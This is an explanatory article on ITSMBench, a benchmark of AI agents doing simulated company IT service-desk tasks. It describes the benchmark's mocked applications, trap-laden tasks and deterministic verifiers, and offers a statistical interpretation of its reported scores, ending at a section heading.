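# ITSMBench, a test of AI agents on company IT service work

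## What is ITSMBench, and what kind of work does it test?

ITSMBench is an open-source test of how well AI systems do the work of a company's IT service desk. Atomicwork, which sells IT service software, and New Measure, a company about which little is public, released it on 12 August 2026. In each of its 89 tasks, a language model receives a support request inside a simulated company and uses that company's software to handle it. When the model stops, a program checks the state of the systems. Atomicwork (2026) reported in its press release that the best-performing model completed 50.56% of the tasks. The company did not name the model there, and the figure is higher than any in the results table of *Introducing ITSMBench*, Atomicwork's web page accompanying the benchmark, where the top score is 46.07%.

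The simulated company uses imitations of 42 commercial software products, including the chat service Slack and the login system Okta. Their data is stored in roughly 1,800 database tables. A model reaches the data through more than 2,000 REST endpoints, which are web addresses that programs use to request information or actions from other programs. The makers tested Anthropic's Opus 5, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol and Terra), xAI's Grok 4.5 and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

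Vibrant Labs has a separate benchmark also called *ITSMBench*, with its own 53 tasks and a different grading method, so scores on the two can't be compared. Its existence makes Atomicwork's claim that its benchmark is the first in this field look doubtful. Atomicwork itself lists EnterpriseOps-Gym, from the software company ServiceNow, as the closest related work, and Vibrant Labs took the starting data for its IT service tasks from EnterpriseOps-Gym.

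### One ticket, from report to closure

IT service management, or ITSM, is the work of handling an organisation's IT requests, faults and changes. The term also covers the software that records this work. The basic record is the ticket, which tracks one request or fault from the first report until somebody closes it.

In a seemingly trivial example from Atomicwork, filled out here with ordinary service-desk procedure, a user says her laptop is slow. Her message opens a ticket, which records who reported the fault, when, on which machine and how urgent it is. In many companies this also starts a clock, because the IT department has promised to respond within a set time. A technician then looks for the cause. Common causes are a full disk or an ageing machine, but here the security software shows that the security team has cut the laptop off from the company network after finding malware on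 it.

So the technician has to confirm the threat, clean the laptop, get it back online and close both tickets, the user's complaint and the security team's alert. If the laptop goes back on the network before it is cleaned, it may infect other machines. If the alert stays open after the cleaning, the next shift may spend its morning chasing a threat that no longer exists. The user sees only the laptop, so her satisfaction is poor evidence that the job is finished.

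ITSM software stores much more than tickets, and most of it affects whether a job is complete. The simulated system that Vibrant Labs built for its own benchmark has around twenty linked tables. They include incidents, which are single faults, and problems, which are underlying causes that may produce many incidents. Other tables hold requests to change a system, an inventory of equipment and software, a catalogue of services that employees can order, help articles, and user permissions. If a technician replaces a laptop but doesn't update the inventory, the user has a new laptop but the company's record is wrong.

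The sample task that Atomicwork publishes is similar to the slow laptop example. Nadia Rahman, who works in finance, writes in a Slack channel that CrowdStrike Falcon, a security product, detected malware on her workstation just after she opened what she thought was a vendor's invoice. She says the machine seems fine now and asks someone to look at the alert and close it. The model plays the IT responder on shift. Its instructions are to work out what happened, contain any threat and return the environment to a safe state before treating the issue as resolved. They also include a warning not to take the alert at face value, a hint that few real tickets contain.

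### L1, L2 and L3

Service desks commonly sort their work into levels by the skill it requires. Front-line staff at level 1 handle simple requests, such as password resets, and pass hard ones up to specialists. Atomicwork uses the same labels but assigns levels by where the work takes effect, regardless of how hard the ticket sounds, so a password reset becomes level 2 work.

In Atomicwork's scheme, L1 is knowledge. The answer already exists in a policy page, an old ticket or a runbook (a written procedure for a known kind of job), and the task is to find it and give it to the person who asked. For example, an employee who asks what a company policy allows only needs the right paragraph. Much of this work never becomes a ticket.

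L2 is service management, which means carrying out users' requests. Atomicwork's example is "send me a password reset link". Even this simple-looking request involves several systems, an identity check and a wait for approval. Without the identity check, the desk could give an impostor access to the account. L2 also includes restoring access to the company's private network, finishing a new employee's set-up, repairing a mailbox and fixing a slow laptop.

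L3 is IT operations. Monitoring software, an audit or the IT team itself usually finds these faults, rather than users. Fixing them means working on infrastructure, such as networks, databases, security certificates and unfinished migrations. In Atomicwork's example, a company has shut down an old data centre, but some traffic still goes there and fails. No single complaint describes the fault, and repairing one connection leaves the others broken, so an engineer has to find everything that still points to the old centre and complete the move.

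ITSMBench covers only L2 and L3. Atomicwork says it left out L1 because models' ability to retrieve answers from a knowledge base is already well understood, and because real deployments don't fail at this task. It gives no figures for either claim, but both are plausible, and including easy look-ups would make the test less able to distinguish between models.

The omission changes what a score can represent. The 50.56% in Atomicwork's release is a share of tasks that the makers wrote at the two harder levels, so the subtitle is loose in presenting it as a share of the requests that enterprise IT teams typically encounter. A desk that also counted its policy questions would presumably see a higher figure. How much higher depends on how many of those questions it logs as tickets, and by Atomicwork's own account many are never logged. The release doesn't give the number of L2 and L3 tasks among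 the 89, but it lists their subjects: identity and access, devices, networking, security operations, infrastructure, and faults that support staff pass on to engineers.

Atomicwork envisions a service desk where automated answers handle L1, a lead AI agent takes the L2 queue and hands specialised cases to other agents, and humans stay involved in L3. The benchmark is stricter than that plan because it tests whether an agent can resolve L3 tasks on its own.

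### The terms in the results

A language model by itself only produces text. An **agent** is a language model that issues a command to a software tool, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next command, repeating this until it stops. Outside research, people use the word much more loosely. Atomicwork complained in June 2026 that the term now covers chatbots that answer common questions and scripts that call one tool.

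The **harness** is the software around the model. It gives the model instructions and tools, runs its commands and returns the results. In a commercial product, it may also store the agent's long-term memory and limit what the agent can access. The ITSMBench results involve three harnesses: Claude Code, which Anthropic makes for its own models; OpenAI's Codex; and Pi, a minimal open-source harness. The harness determines what information the model receives and how it can act, so the same model can score differently in different harnesses, and each result applies to a specific combination of model and harness.

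Many current models can work through a problem in text before they act, and the **thinking level** sets how much of this they do. The results table includes six levels (off, low, medium, high, xhigh and max), although no model appears at all six. GPT-5.6 Sol produced an average of about 4,100 tokens (words or pieces of words) with thinking off and about 12,200 at xhigh. Customers pay for tokens, so the setting affects the bill as well as the score.

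A **trial** is one attempt by one model, in one harness, at one task. Because text generation involves some chance, the same model can pass a task in one trial and fail it in another under identical conditions. Testers therefore run each task several times.

**Pass@1** is the share of tasks that a model passes on a single attempt, averaged over those repeated trials. If a model attempts two tasks five times each and passes the first every time and the second once, its rates are 100% and 20%, and its pass@1 is 60%. A lucky success counts only as one trial among several. This suits a service desk, where an agent normally gets one attempt at a live system and a failed attempt may leave damage.

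The results table has 19 rows, each for one model at one thinking level in one harness. The top row, labeled "claude-opus-5 [high]" and "claude-code", shows that Opus 5 at the high thinking level in Claude Code passed a task on a single attempt 46.07% of the time.

### The makers

Vijay Rayapati, Kiran Darisi and Parsuram Vijayasankar founded Atomicwork in 2022. Darisi and Vijayasankar had been on the founding team of Freshworks, a customer-service software company, according to The Next Web's *Atomicwork launches AI workers that IT departments can hire, budget, and audit*. Atomicwork is based in Palo Alto, California, and has raised $40.3 million. Its main product is an ITSM platform, which it also sells for similar work in departments such as human resources and finance.

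On 9 June 2026, two months before the benchmark came out, Atomicwork (2026) announced the general release of what it calls its AI Workforce Platform, which supplies "AI Coworkers". In the terms above, a coworker is an agent whose harness gives it a standing job, a spending limit, defined permissions and a log of everything it does. A general coworker called Atom answers employees in Slack, Microsoft Teams, email and elsewhere. Specialised coworkers handle incidents, access requests and onboarding, pass work to one another, and hand over to a human when necessary. A company that already uses ServiceNow or Jira Service Management, two established ITSM products, can run the coworkers on top of it.

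At the launch, Atomicwork listed seven specialists in its first line-up: a device engineer, a network engineer, a cloud engineer, an access manager, an incident manager, a security engineer and an HR specialist. ITSMBench's 89 tasks are modelled on five roles (device, network, access, security operations and compliance), and all but compliance have a direct counterpart among these coworkers. Atomicwork's current product page, *AI Workforce for Enterprise IT*, also promotes letting customers choose the harness and the model that power a coworker, and ITSMBench compares harnesses and models. Atomicwork has thus built a test of the work it sells, so it has an obvious interest in the results.

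It is hard to tell from outside how well the coworkers perform. In the June release, the chief information officer of Zuora, a customer, credited two years on Atomicwork's platform with halving the number of tickets, but those two years came before the coworkers' general release. The Next Web noted that Atomicwork had not disclosed its revenue, its number of customers, or how many coworkers are in use. It also called the company's phrase "first governed AI workforce" a marketing claim, since ServiceNow, Moveworks and Aisera also sell controls for AI agents.

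Little information is available about New Measure. The August release quotes its chief executive, Arushi Gandhi, and credits the two companies with building the benchmark jointly, but its closing paragraph describes only Atomicwork's business. The trade press has not supplied the missing details. Open Source For You's *Atomicwork And New Measure Open Source AI Benchmark For ITSM* repeats Gandhi's title and part of the quotation. It remains unclear what New Measure sells, who pays it and how the two companies divided the work. The benchmark is easier to inspect than the company because its makers published every task, environment and check, which anyone with the computing budget can rerun.

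## How are the simulated company, the tasks and the grading built?

Atomicwork divides each test environment into five parts: tools, data, tasks, agent and verifiers. The tools and data make up the simulated company, and the task supplies the ticket that the agent works on. The verifiers are programmed checks that run after the agent stops.

### Tools

The imitation products, or mocked applications, accept the same kinds of request as the real ones, but each has only a test database behind it. If an agent suspends a user in the mock Okta, the mock records the suspension and no real employee loses access. Besides Okta and Slack, the mocks include Gmail, Jira Service Management and ServiceNow. They also include PagerDuty, which alerts on-call engineers; Snipe-IT, which keeps an inventory of equipment; and Microsoft's Defender and Intune, which protect and manage computers.

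The agent acts by calling the mocks' REST endpoints, so it doesn't have to find buttons on a screen. One endpoint might return a laptop's record when the agent sends its serial number, while another might cut the laptop off from the network. The agent has to choose the right endpoint and fill in the right values, which can mean looking up the laptop's internal ID somewhere else first. *We built an AI agent for ServiceNow* (King and Mendis, 2026) describes a commercial agent that also uses programming interfaces. Its first version, in early 2025, clicked through web pages, and the company later connected it directly to the interfaces because that was faster.

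The 42 applications have 2,000 endpoints and 1,800 tables in total, an average of roughly 48 endpoints and 43 tables each. The mocks probably cover a working subset of the real products' REST endpoints, although Atomicwork says it has mocked all of them. GitHub's real interface alone has several hundred endpoints, far more than the average mock. Atomicwork also says the suite has about 200 tools but doesn't explain how they relate to the 2,000 endpoints. One tool may bundle several endpoints.

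An agent faces only some of the 42 applications at a time. At the start of a task, the test software launches a mock of each system that the ticket touches. One task involves seven systems, which would have about 330 endpoints in total if they were of average size. That is still a lot to search, but much less than the full simulated company. If the software launches no irrelevant systems as decoys, the list of running applications is also a clue to where the problem lies.

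Atomicwork deliberately varies how an agent finds the tools. Some tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to software. An MCP server sends the agent a list of its tools, with a description of each and the values it needs. Other tools come with a skill file, named Skill.md, which contains instructions for a particular kind of job, but the agent has to open the file to read them. The remaining tools are plain REST endpoints with neither a list nor a skill file, so the agent may have to search for documentation or try a likely address and learn from the error message.

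Atomicwork says it chose this variety because real companies have the same mixture. The variety also lets the makers measure tool discovery, or finding which interfaces a task needs, which they couldn't do if the test supplied the right tools at the start. But the published discovery rates are overall figures for each model, with no breakdown by route, so a low rate could come from unopened skill files, badly documented endpoints or something else.

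Atomicwork also has a commercial reason to care about discovery. Dotson (2026), in *Atomicwork launches certified AI coworker marketplace for enterprise IT and security*, reported that the marketplace's coworkers already have the skills and integrations for their roles. Outside developers will be able to add more through an MCP store and a skill registry. Customers who buy a coworker are paying partly to avoid the search that ITSMBench requires of agents.

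### Data

Each task comes with a seed file, a set of starting records that fills the databases before the run. Atomicwork says the data is the part of the benchmark it would defend hardest, because the same password reset can go smoothly in one company and fail in a dozen ways in another. The tickets would be worded identically, and only the records would differ. For example, the security team at the second company might have locked the account on purpose.

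Atomicwork reports the size of only one task, which involves a red team, a group that attacks its own company's systems with permission to test the defences. The task's seed file has about 1,300 records across seven systems, an average of fewer than 190 per system. No single record fully explains what happened, so the agent has to notice that a record in one system changes the meaning of a record in another. This makes the task hard, rather than the volume of data, since a sizeable company would log more than 190 sign-ins in a day.

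The makers wrote this data with people who have run service desks, who added awkward complications from their own experience. Using real tickets would be difficult. RapDev, an IT services firm with its own benchmark for work on ServiceNow, argues that people who do this work can't share their tickets or integration designs, and that tests built from scraped customer material are contaminated, leaked or both. Invented data avoids these problems, but it contains only the complications its writers thought to include.

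### Tasks

IT experts and the benchmark team wrote the 89 tasks together, and Atomicwork holds all of them to three rules. First, no single tool call may give the agent everything it needs. Second, an action counts as safe only if a second system corroborates the evidence for it. Third, the trap in each task must be able to catch even a careful reader, because a task tests little if checking the obvious systems is enough to avoid its trap.

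These rules exclude simple tasks, such as a password reset with no complications or a fault that the first log entry explains. Every task contains a trap by design, while at most service desks some requests don't. The rule about careful readers depends on the authors' judgment of what such a reader would check, and Atomicwork doesn't report having tried the tasks on human technicians.

The published sample task, the malware alert on Nadia Rahman's workstation, shows roughly what the rules produce. Atomicwork's web page contains only the task's prompt, so the backstory and checks below are invented examples that fit the rules.

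Suppose that the fake invoice contained a program that copied the login session stored in Nadia's browser before CrowdStrike Falcon quarantined the file. Twenty minutes later, an attacker used the copied session to enter her account from another country and set her mailbox to forward any email about payments to an outside address. The same email is unopened in a colleague's inbox, and a finance server that the whole department uses holds a real invoice with the same file name.

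A shallow response starts with the Falcon alert. The record shows that Falcon quarantined the file and has detected nothing since, and Nadia says her machine feels fine. The agent marks the alert as resolved, closes the ticket and tells her in Slack that the software blocked the threat. That is true, and she has what she asked for, but the attacker is still reading her mail.

A thorough agent would start by taking the machine's name, the time of the detection and the file's fingerprint (a code computed from its contents) from the Falcon alert, and checking in the equipment inventory that the machine is Nadia's. Then it would look for the email in Gmail and see that the sender's address doesn't belong to the vendor and that a colleague received the same message. Okta's sign-in records would show the foreign session. This is the corroboration from a second system, and it shows that Nadia's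 account was stolen even though the file was blocked. Since she works in finance and the attacker has been inside her account, the agent would also check her mailbox settings and find the forwarding rule.

The agent would then contain the incident by isolating the workstation, ending Nadia's open sessions, resetting her password, deleting the forwarding rule and removing the colleague's copy of the email. Before touching the finance server, it would compare file fingerprints, see that the invoice there is a different file, and leave the server running. Finally, it would record the real cause in the incident ticket, make sure the alert and the ticket agree, and tell Nadia why she can't use her machine yet.

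This version can mislead an agent because the quarantine worked. Falcon's record is accurate, but it doesn't reveal the stolen session, however carefully the agent reads it.

### Agent

Atomicwork describes the agent in less detail than the other four parts. It doesn't state how many steps an agent may take or how long it may run.

Such limits can matter a lot. Vibrant Labs, which has a separate benchmark also called ITSMBench, at first allowed agents 12 turns per task. One of its tasks needs at least 16 actions, so no agent could have finished it. Vibrant Labs raised the default to 30 and warns that scores under different limits aren't comparable. In Atomicwork's test, Opus 5 produced an average of 33,300 tokens per trial at the max thinking level, so any limit there probably isn't very tight. Still, an investigation across seven systems takes many calls, so rerunning the test with a lower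 limit could be enough to lower the score.

It is also unclear whether the agent can ask anyone questions. In Vibrant Labs' test, a language model plays a colleague who answers questions but volunteers nothing. Atomicwork mentions no such character. A human responder would probably start by asking Nadia whether she had typed her password anywhere. If nobody in the simulated company replies, an agent can succeed only by working everything out from the records, and will fail if it waits for an answer.

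### Verifiers

Experts wrote 10 to 30 verifiers for each task. Atomicwork says the grading covers whether the agent made the right judgment, completed all the necessary operations, and avoided unsafe or excessive changes. The table applies these criteria to the invented version of Nadia's case.

| What a verifier could check | What it would test | Shallow response | Thorough response |
|---|---|---|---|
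| The incident record gives a stolen session as the cause | Judgment | Fails | Passes |
| The attacker's session has ended and Nadia has a new password | Completeness | Fails | Passes |
| The forwarding rule is gone | Completeness | Fails | Passes |
| The colleague's copy of the email is gone | Completeness | Fails | Passes |
| The finance server is still on the network | Restraint | Passes | Passes |
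| No other employee has lost access | Restraint | Passes | Passes |

The shallow response passes two of the six checks. An agent that did nothing would also pass two, because it would take no excessive actions. This is a good reason not to give partial credit.

All the verifiers are deterministic, so the same final databases always produce the same verdict. Atomicwork doesn't use a language model as a judge. According to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, EnterpriseOps-Gym is also graded on the final state of its databases. The main advantage of grading this way is that an agent can't pass just by saying the right things. Vibrant Labs reports that in its own test, an agent setting up a new employee held a flawless conversation, and the AI judge that read the transcript approved everything. But the agent had registered the employee's laptop at the wrong site, and only the database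 comparison revealed the error.

But some parts of the job are hard to check this way. A program can confirm that the agent posted a message to Nadia in Slack, and perhaps that the message contains a certain word. It can't reliably check whether the explanation is accurate or whether she would understand it. Vibrant Labs keeps an AI judge alongside its database comparison for this reason. Checks on the final state can also miss earlier mistakes. If an agent put the infected workstation back on the network for ten minutes and then isolated it again, the device's final record could still look correct. A verifier would catch this only if the mock kept a history of changes and the verifier checked it.

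Vibrant Labs and Atomicwork also compare databases differently. Vibrant Labs replays a reference sequence of actions on a fresh copy of the data and compares the result with the agent's, record by record. Any unexpected change counts against the agent, though this may also penalize harmless differences in approach. Atomicwork's verifiers are separate statements about the databases. They can allow different solutions, but an agent could damage a record that no verifier mentions and still pass. The quality of the grading depends heavily on whether the experts foresaw both the acceptable solutions and the likely damage. For instance, a verifier that required a new password would fail an agent that suspended Nadia's account, even though suspension would shut the attacker out just as well as ending her sessions and resetting her password.

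Every task also comes with a reference solution. The makers run it and leave the task out if the solution fails any check, which rules out tasks with contradictory checks and tasks that nobody could pass. This doesn't show that an agent could work out the solution from the evidence, since whoever wrote the solution presumably already knew the answer. It also doesn't show that the verifiers would accept a different correct solution or reject every wrong one.

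Errors of this kind turn up in well-known benchmarks after release. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes how an audit of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of agents on command-line work, led to a revised version, 2.1, with changes to some of the tasks. Artificial Analysis also lists a version 4.1 that has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 and differs only in its updated verifiers. Atomicwork acknowledges that its own benchmark may contain errors and asks for feedback.

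Publishing the tasks and checks lets outsiders look for such errors, but developers could also train future models on the answers, deliberately or by accident. RapDev puts a unique marker in every task file of its benchmark so that developers can recognise the files and keep them out of training data. Atomicwork mentions no similar precaution. It calls ITSMBench open source, but neither its web page nor its press release names a licence. A company needs that information to know whether it may modify the environments or build them into a product. The Apache 2.0 licence that turns up in searches for ITSMBench belongs to Vibrant Labs' benchmark.

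### Does one failed check fail the task?

Atomicwork doesn't say outright whether an agent has to pass all of a task's verifiers, but the scores suggest that it does. All 19 scores in the results table match a whole number of passes out of 890, which is the total that 89 tasks with ten trials each would give. The top score of 46.07%, for example, is 410 passes. Fewer than one in ten two-decimal percentages would match a whole number of passes by chance, so Atomicwork almost certainly counted each trial as a pass or a fail.

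The pass mark could still be below 100%, but a lenient one would make little sense. Atomicwork criticises EnterpriseOps-Gym for letting agents pass with much of the work unfinished, and it requires its own reference solutions to pass every check. It also says that an agent must leave every system it touched clean and consistent to pass.

If every check has to pass, a small chance of failing each one can add up to a large chance of failing the task. An agent that passes each check independently with probability *p* will pass a task with *n* checks with probability *pⁿ*.

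| Chance of passing each check | Task with 10 checks | Task with 20 checks | Task with 30 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 97% | 74% | 54% | 40% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 4% |

An agent that gets 97% of the details right would thus complete only about half of the tasks with 20 checks. This estimate also depends on how finely the checks divide the work. One expert might write a single check for "the account is secure", while another writes separate checks for the session, the password and the forwarding rule. The second version gives a careless agent no more ways to go wrong, but it looks harder in a calculation that treats every check as independent.

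Checks in a real task aren't independent. An agent that never looks at Okta will miss the foreign session and probably the forwarding rule as well. When failures cluster like this, fewer trials fail. An agent that passes each of 20 checks 97% of the time would pass the task 97% of the time if all its failures fell in the same trials, but only 40% of the time if no trial contained more than one failure. The 54% in the table is for independent checks, and since misunderstandings tend to cause several failures at once, the true figure would probably be higher.

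The pass rate doesn't show how close an agent came on the tasks it failed. If each task had 20 independent checks, an agent could score 46% by passing about 96% of the individual checks, and its failed attempts would usually be nearly complete. An agent that handled 46% of the tickets perfectly and misunderstood the rest would get the same score. A company could fix many of the first agent's failures with a short checklist, but that wouldn't help the second agent much. Pass rates for individual checks would distinguish the two cases, but Atomicwork's results table doesn't include them.

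Strict grading doesn't always produce low scores, though. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) applied an explicit all-or-nothing rule to 555 tasks involving customer records. Depending on the task, the checks cover the agent's actions, their order, its reply and the final data, including records it was supposed to leave alone. The sixteen systems tested still passed between 64.32% and 83.60% of the tasks. So the all-or-nothing rule alone can't explain why no row in Atomicwork's table reaches 50%. The number of checks and the difficulty of the tasks must matter too.

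## What does the score of 50.56% mean, and how certain is it?

A score of 50.56% matches 45 passes on 89 tasks (45 ÷ 89 = 0.5056), but it could also be an average over repeated trials, such as 225 passes in 445 attempts. Atomicwork didn't identify the model or harness that produced the score in its press release. The highest score in the results table is 46.07%, which Opus 5 achieved in Claude Code at both the high and max thinking levels.

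The 50.56% is most likely Opus 5's score in Pi. Atomicwork says Opus 5 did better in Pi than in Claude Code at every thinking level, but the table leaves out its Pi results. No other model fits. The highest Pi score in the table for Grok 4.5 or GLM-5.2 is 45.39%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 39.10% in Codex, and moving it to Pi apparently changed its scores by only a point or two. Atomicwork's ranking charts also use Pi at the high thinking level for every model, so the release's headline figure may well come from them.

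Some details fit the Pi explanation less well. Atomicwork says that switching harnesses moved Opus 5 by seven points, but the difference between 46.07% and 50.56% is only about four and a half. The seven points would have to come from the low or medium thinking level, where Opus 5 started from a lower score. The release's separate rates for finding the right tools (70.2%) and for finishing the task with them (63.5%) multiply to about 45%, which matches neither score. The release also puts GLM-5.2's cost at $0.25 per trial, while the table has $0.26 and $0.33, so the makers may have revised their figures after August. Atomicwork doesn't confirm the Pi explanation in the release or in the text of the web page, so it remains an inference, though a fairly strong one.

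### The results table

These are each model's highest and lowest scores in the table as of 27 September 2026. The cost is the average per trial.

| Model | Harness | Thinking level | Pass@1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Claude Code | high | 46.07% ± 1.99 | $1.75 |
| Opus 5 | Claude Code | medium | 38.76% ± 1.58 | $1.54 |
| Grok 4.5 | Pi | high | 45.39% ± 2.47 | $0.71 |
| Grok 4.5 | Pi | low | 29.66% ± 1.92 | $0.30 |
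| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | xhigh | 39.10% ± 2.51 | $1.53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | off | 19.33% ± 1.95 | $0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | xhigh | 29.44% ± 1.89 | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | off | 10.56% ± 1.44 | $0.35 |
| GLM-5.2 | Pi | high | 19.78% ± 2.28 | $0.26 |
| GLM-5.2 | Pi | xhigh | 19.10% ± 1.80 | $0.33 |

Opus 5 also scored 46.07% at the max thinking level, for $2.46 per trial. Grok 4.5 scored within a point of that for less than a third of the price. The gap between a model's best and worst thinking levels is often larger than the gap between models, so a score for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, means little unless the thinking level is given.

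"Best-performing" means the best of the five models in the table. The release mentions models from "other developers", but Atomicwork names no others. The most obvious omission is Claude Fable 5. Less than three weeks before the benchmark came out, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 described Fable 5 as the company's most capable generally available model and said Opus 5 was not more capable overall. On 8 July, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Grok 4.5 fourth on its general index of model ability, behind Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Atomicwork tested successors to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 but did not test Fable 5, which led the index.

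Results on other tests don't settle whether Fable 5 would have beaten 50.56% on ITSMBench. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of 74 difficult tasks, Fable 5 scored 33.8%, almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.4% and far above Grok 4.5 at 17.8%. But in Terminal-Bench's results on a separate set of science tasks, Opus 5 scored higher than Fable 5 in every domain except mathematics. Grok 4.5 scored about half as much as Sol on Terminal-Bench 3.0 but more than Sol on ITSMBench, so a model's rank on one test is a poor predictor of its rank on the other. The harnesses also differed.

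Google's models are also missing from ITSMBench, even though they can run on tests of IT work. According to Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 30% and Google's open model Gemma 4 31B scored 37% on ITBench-AA, where models must find the causes of faults in cloud systems. We can't tell from their absence how well they would do on ITSMBench.

By late September, Atomicwork's table still listed only the original five models. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark released that month, already included Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The 50.56% therefore covers only five models from the summer of 2026, and a newer model could well score higher.

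### The margins of about two points

Each score in the table has a margin after it, mostly of about two percentage points. Atomicwork doesn't explain in the text of its page what the margins measure or how many trials it ran, but the figures narrow down the possible answers to both questions.

Atomicwork probably ran the Grok, GPT and GLM models five times on each task. That would give 445 attempts per row, and all 15 of these models' scores match a whole number of passes out of 445. Grok's 45.39%, for example, is 202 passes. Ten trials per task would also fit, but only if all 15 rows happened to have an even number of passes out of 890, which has about a 1 in 33,000 chance.

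Opus 5 is different, because its score of 39.89% at the low thinking level would require 177.5 passes out of 445, which is impossible. All four of its Claude Code scores fit two trials per task, or any larger even number. Fewer trials normally mean wider margins, but Opus 5's margins are no wider than the others', so it may have had more than two trials per task.

The margins could be standard errors or 95% margins. A standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the long-run score, which is the average that endless repetition would give. A 95% margin is about twice as wide, and the range it gives around a measured score should contain the long-run score 95% of the time.

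The printed margins are more likely to be 95% margins than standard errors, because they look too large for standard errors of a rerun. Grok 4.5 at medium thinking, for example, is listed at 40.00% ± 2.74. If each of 445 attempts had an independent 40% chance of passing, the standard error would be √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 445), or 2.3 points. Reruns of the same tasks should vary less than that, because an agent passes some tasks nearly every time and fails others nearly every time. Yet the printed margin is larger, and ten of the 15 five-trial rows exceed the limit calculated in the same way from their own scores. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, whose sample command also runs each task five times, shows margins of similar size.

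On this reading, the margins measure how far a score might move if Atomicwork ran the same agent on the same 89 tasks again. Opus 5's best score is seven points above Sol's, and the combined margin for that difference is about three points (√(1.99² + 2.51²) = 3.2). Opus 5 in Claude Code therefore almost certainly does better than Sol in Codex on these 89 tasks. The 0.68-point gap between Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 could easily be due to chance variation between runs.

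### What 89 tasks can show

A company choosing an agent wants to know how it would do on other tasks like these 89, and running the same 89 again can't show that. If the experts had written a different set, it might have included more tasks about network faults or fewer about stolen sessions, and every model's score would have changed.

A simple calculation gives the size of this uncertainty. Treat each task as one pass or fail and the 89 tasks as a random draw from a large pool of similar tasks. With 45 passes:

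- The pass rate is 45 ÷ 89 = 0.506.
- The standard error is √(0.506 × 0.494 ÷ 89) = 0.053, or 5.3 points.
- The 95% interval is 50.6 ± 1.96 × 5.3, which runs from about 40% to 61%.

This interval is roughly five times as wide as the printed margins would imply. Repeated trials average out the luck in each attempt, but if the printed margins are 95% margins, five trials per task would narrow the interval by only about a point on each side. The rest of the uncertainty comes from some tasks being harder than others, and only more tasks can reduce it. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 385 tasks.

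ITSMBench's margin of error is between those of two other benchmarks. Microsoft's ThinkingBox-Bench, which tests agents on business software, has 507 tasks, and each model attempted every task 20 times. By the same calculation, a score near 50% there has a margin of a little over four points. Specific Labs scored 640 attempts in Real-SWE, but those attempts covered only ten tasks, so as an estimate for other tasks of the same kind, the score could have a margin as large as 30 points.

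Experts wrote the 89 tasks to Atomicwork's rules, with a trap in each, rather than drawing them at random from real tickets. The range from 40% to 61% therefore covers only other tasks that the same people might have written in the same way. The pass rate on requests that reach an actual service desk could be well outside it. If several tasks share a trap or a style of writing, they also amount to fewer than 89 independent tests, and the range should be wider.

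The same calculation for each model's best setting in the table gives these intervals:

| Model and harness | Score | 95% interval for similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Claude Code | 46.07% | 36% to 56% |
| Grok 4.5, Pi | 45.39% | 35% to 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 39.10% | 29% to 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 29.44% | 20% to 39% |
| GLM-5.2, Pi | 19.78% | 12% to 28% |

A cautious reader would rank two models only when their intervals don't overlap. On ITSMBench, GLM-5.2 would then rank below Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and, narrowly, Sol, and no other pair could be ranked.

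The rule is stricter than necessary, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the scores is too large to attribute to chance. Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each lead Terra by 16 or 17 points, which is more than the 95% margin of about 14 points for those differences. Opus 5's seven-point lead over Sol could be due to chance, and so could Sol's lead over Terra and Terra's over GLM-5.2, which are both just under ten points. If Opus 5 did score 50.56% in Pi, it beat Grok 4.5 in the same harness by about five points, which is also too little to establish a lead on new tasks.

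All the models faced the same 89 tasks, but these comparisons treat each model as if it had faced its own set. Comparing two models task by task can be more precise. Only the tasks that one passes and the other fails help show which is better.

Opus 5 passed about six more tasks than Sol. How strongly this suggests that Opus 5 is better depends on how many tasks only one of the two models passed. If there were six such tasks and Opus 5 passed all of them, the lead would be decent evidence, because equally good models would produce a split that one-sided only about 3% of the time. If there were 20, and Opus 5 passed 13 and Sol passed seven, the evidence would be weaker, because equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The overall scores would be the same in both cases, so only the results for each task would show which is true.

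### 73 of 89 tasks

Atomicwork also reports that 73 of the 89 tasks (82%) were solved at least once by at least one model. This figure pools every model and every trial, so it is not a success rate. A task counts as solved even if Opus 5 and Sol failed it every time and Grok 4.5 passed it once in five attempts.

With so many attempts, agents are likely to pass a task at least once even if they rarely pass it. If the trial counts inferred above are right, the rows in the table add up to at least 83 attempts at each task, not counting any Pi runs that the table omits. A task that agents passed 3% of the time would have about a 92% chance of at least one pass in 83 attempts. Even at 1%, the chance would be over 50%.

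A service desk couldn't close all 73 of those tasks as real tickets, because someone would have to know which model to use on each ticket and which of its attempts to keep. The benchmark's verifiers identify the successful attempts afterwards, but a real ticket has no verifiers, and the failed attempts would already have changed live systems. The 82% is better read as a ceiling on what any combination of these models could solve if the right attempt were always picked. Atomicwork says no single model solved the full set, but neither the text of the release nor the web page gives a count for each model.

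For a service desk, testing whether an agent succeeds on every attempt is more useful than testing whether it succeeds at least once. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes Microsoft's ThinkingBox as testing whether an agent can do the same job 20 times in a row. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt is virtually certain to succeed at least once in 20 attempts, but has only about a 12% chance of succeeding on all 20.

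The 16 tasks that no model ever solved could be extremely hard, or some of them could have faults that the reference solutions didn't expose. Even if all 16 were faulty and Atomicwork removed them, the best score would rise only to 45 out of 73, or about 62%.

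## Do the harness, more thinking or a mix of models change the result?

The harness and the thinking level both change the result. Opus 5 scored up to seven points higher in Pi than in Claude Code. In the results table, GPT-5.6 Sol's score doubled between its lowest and highest thinking levels. Atomicwork expects a pair of models to beat any single one but reports no run that tests this.

### The harness

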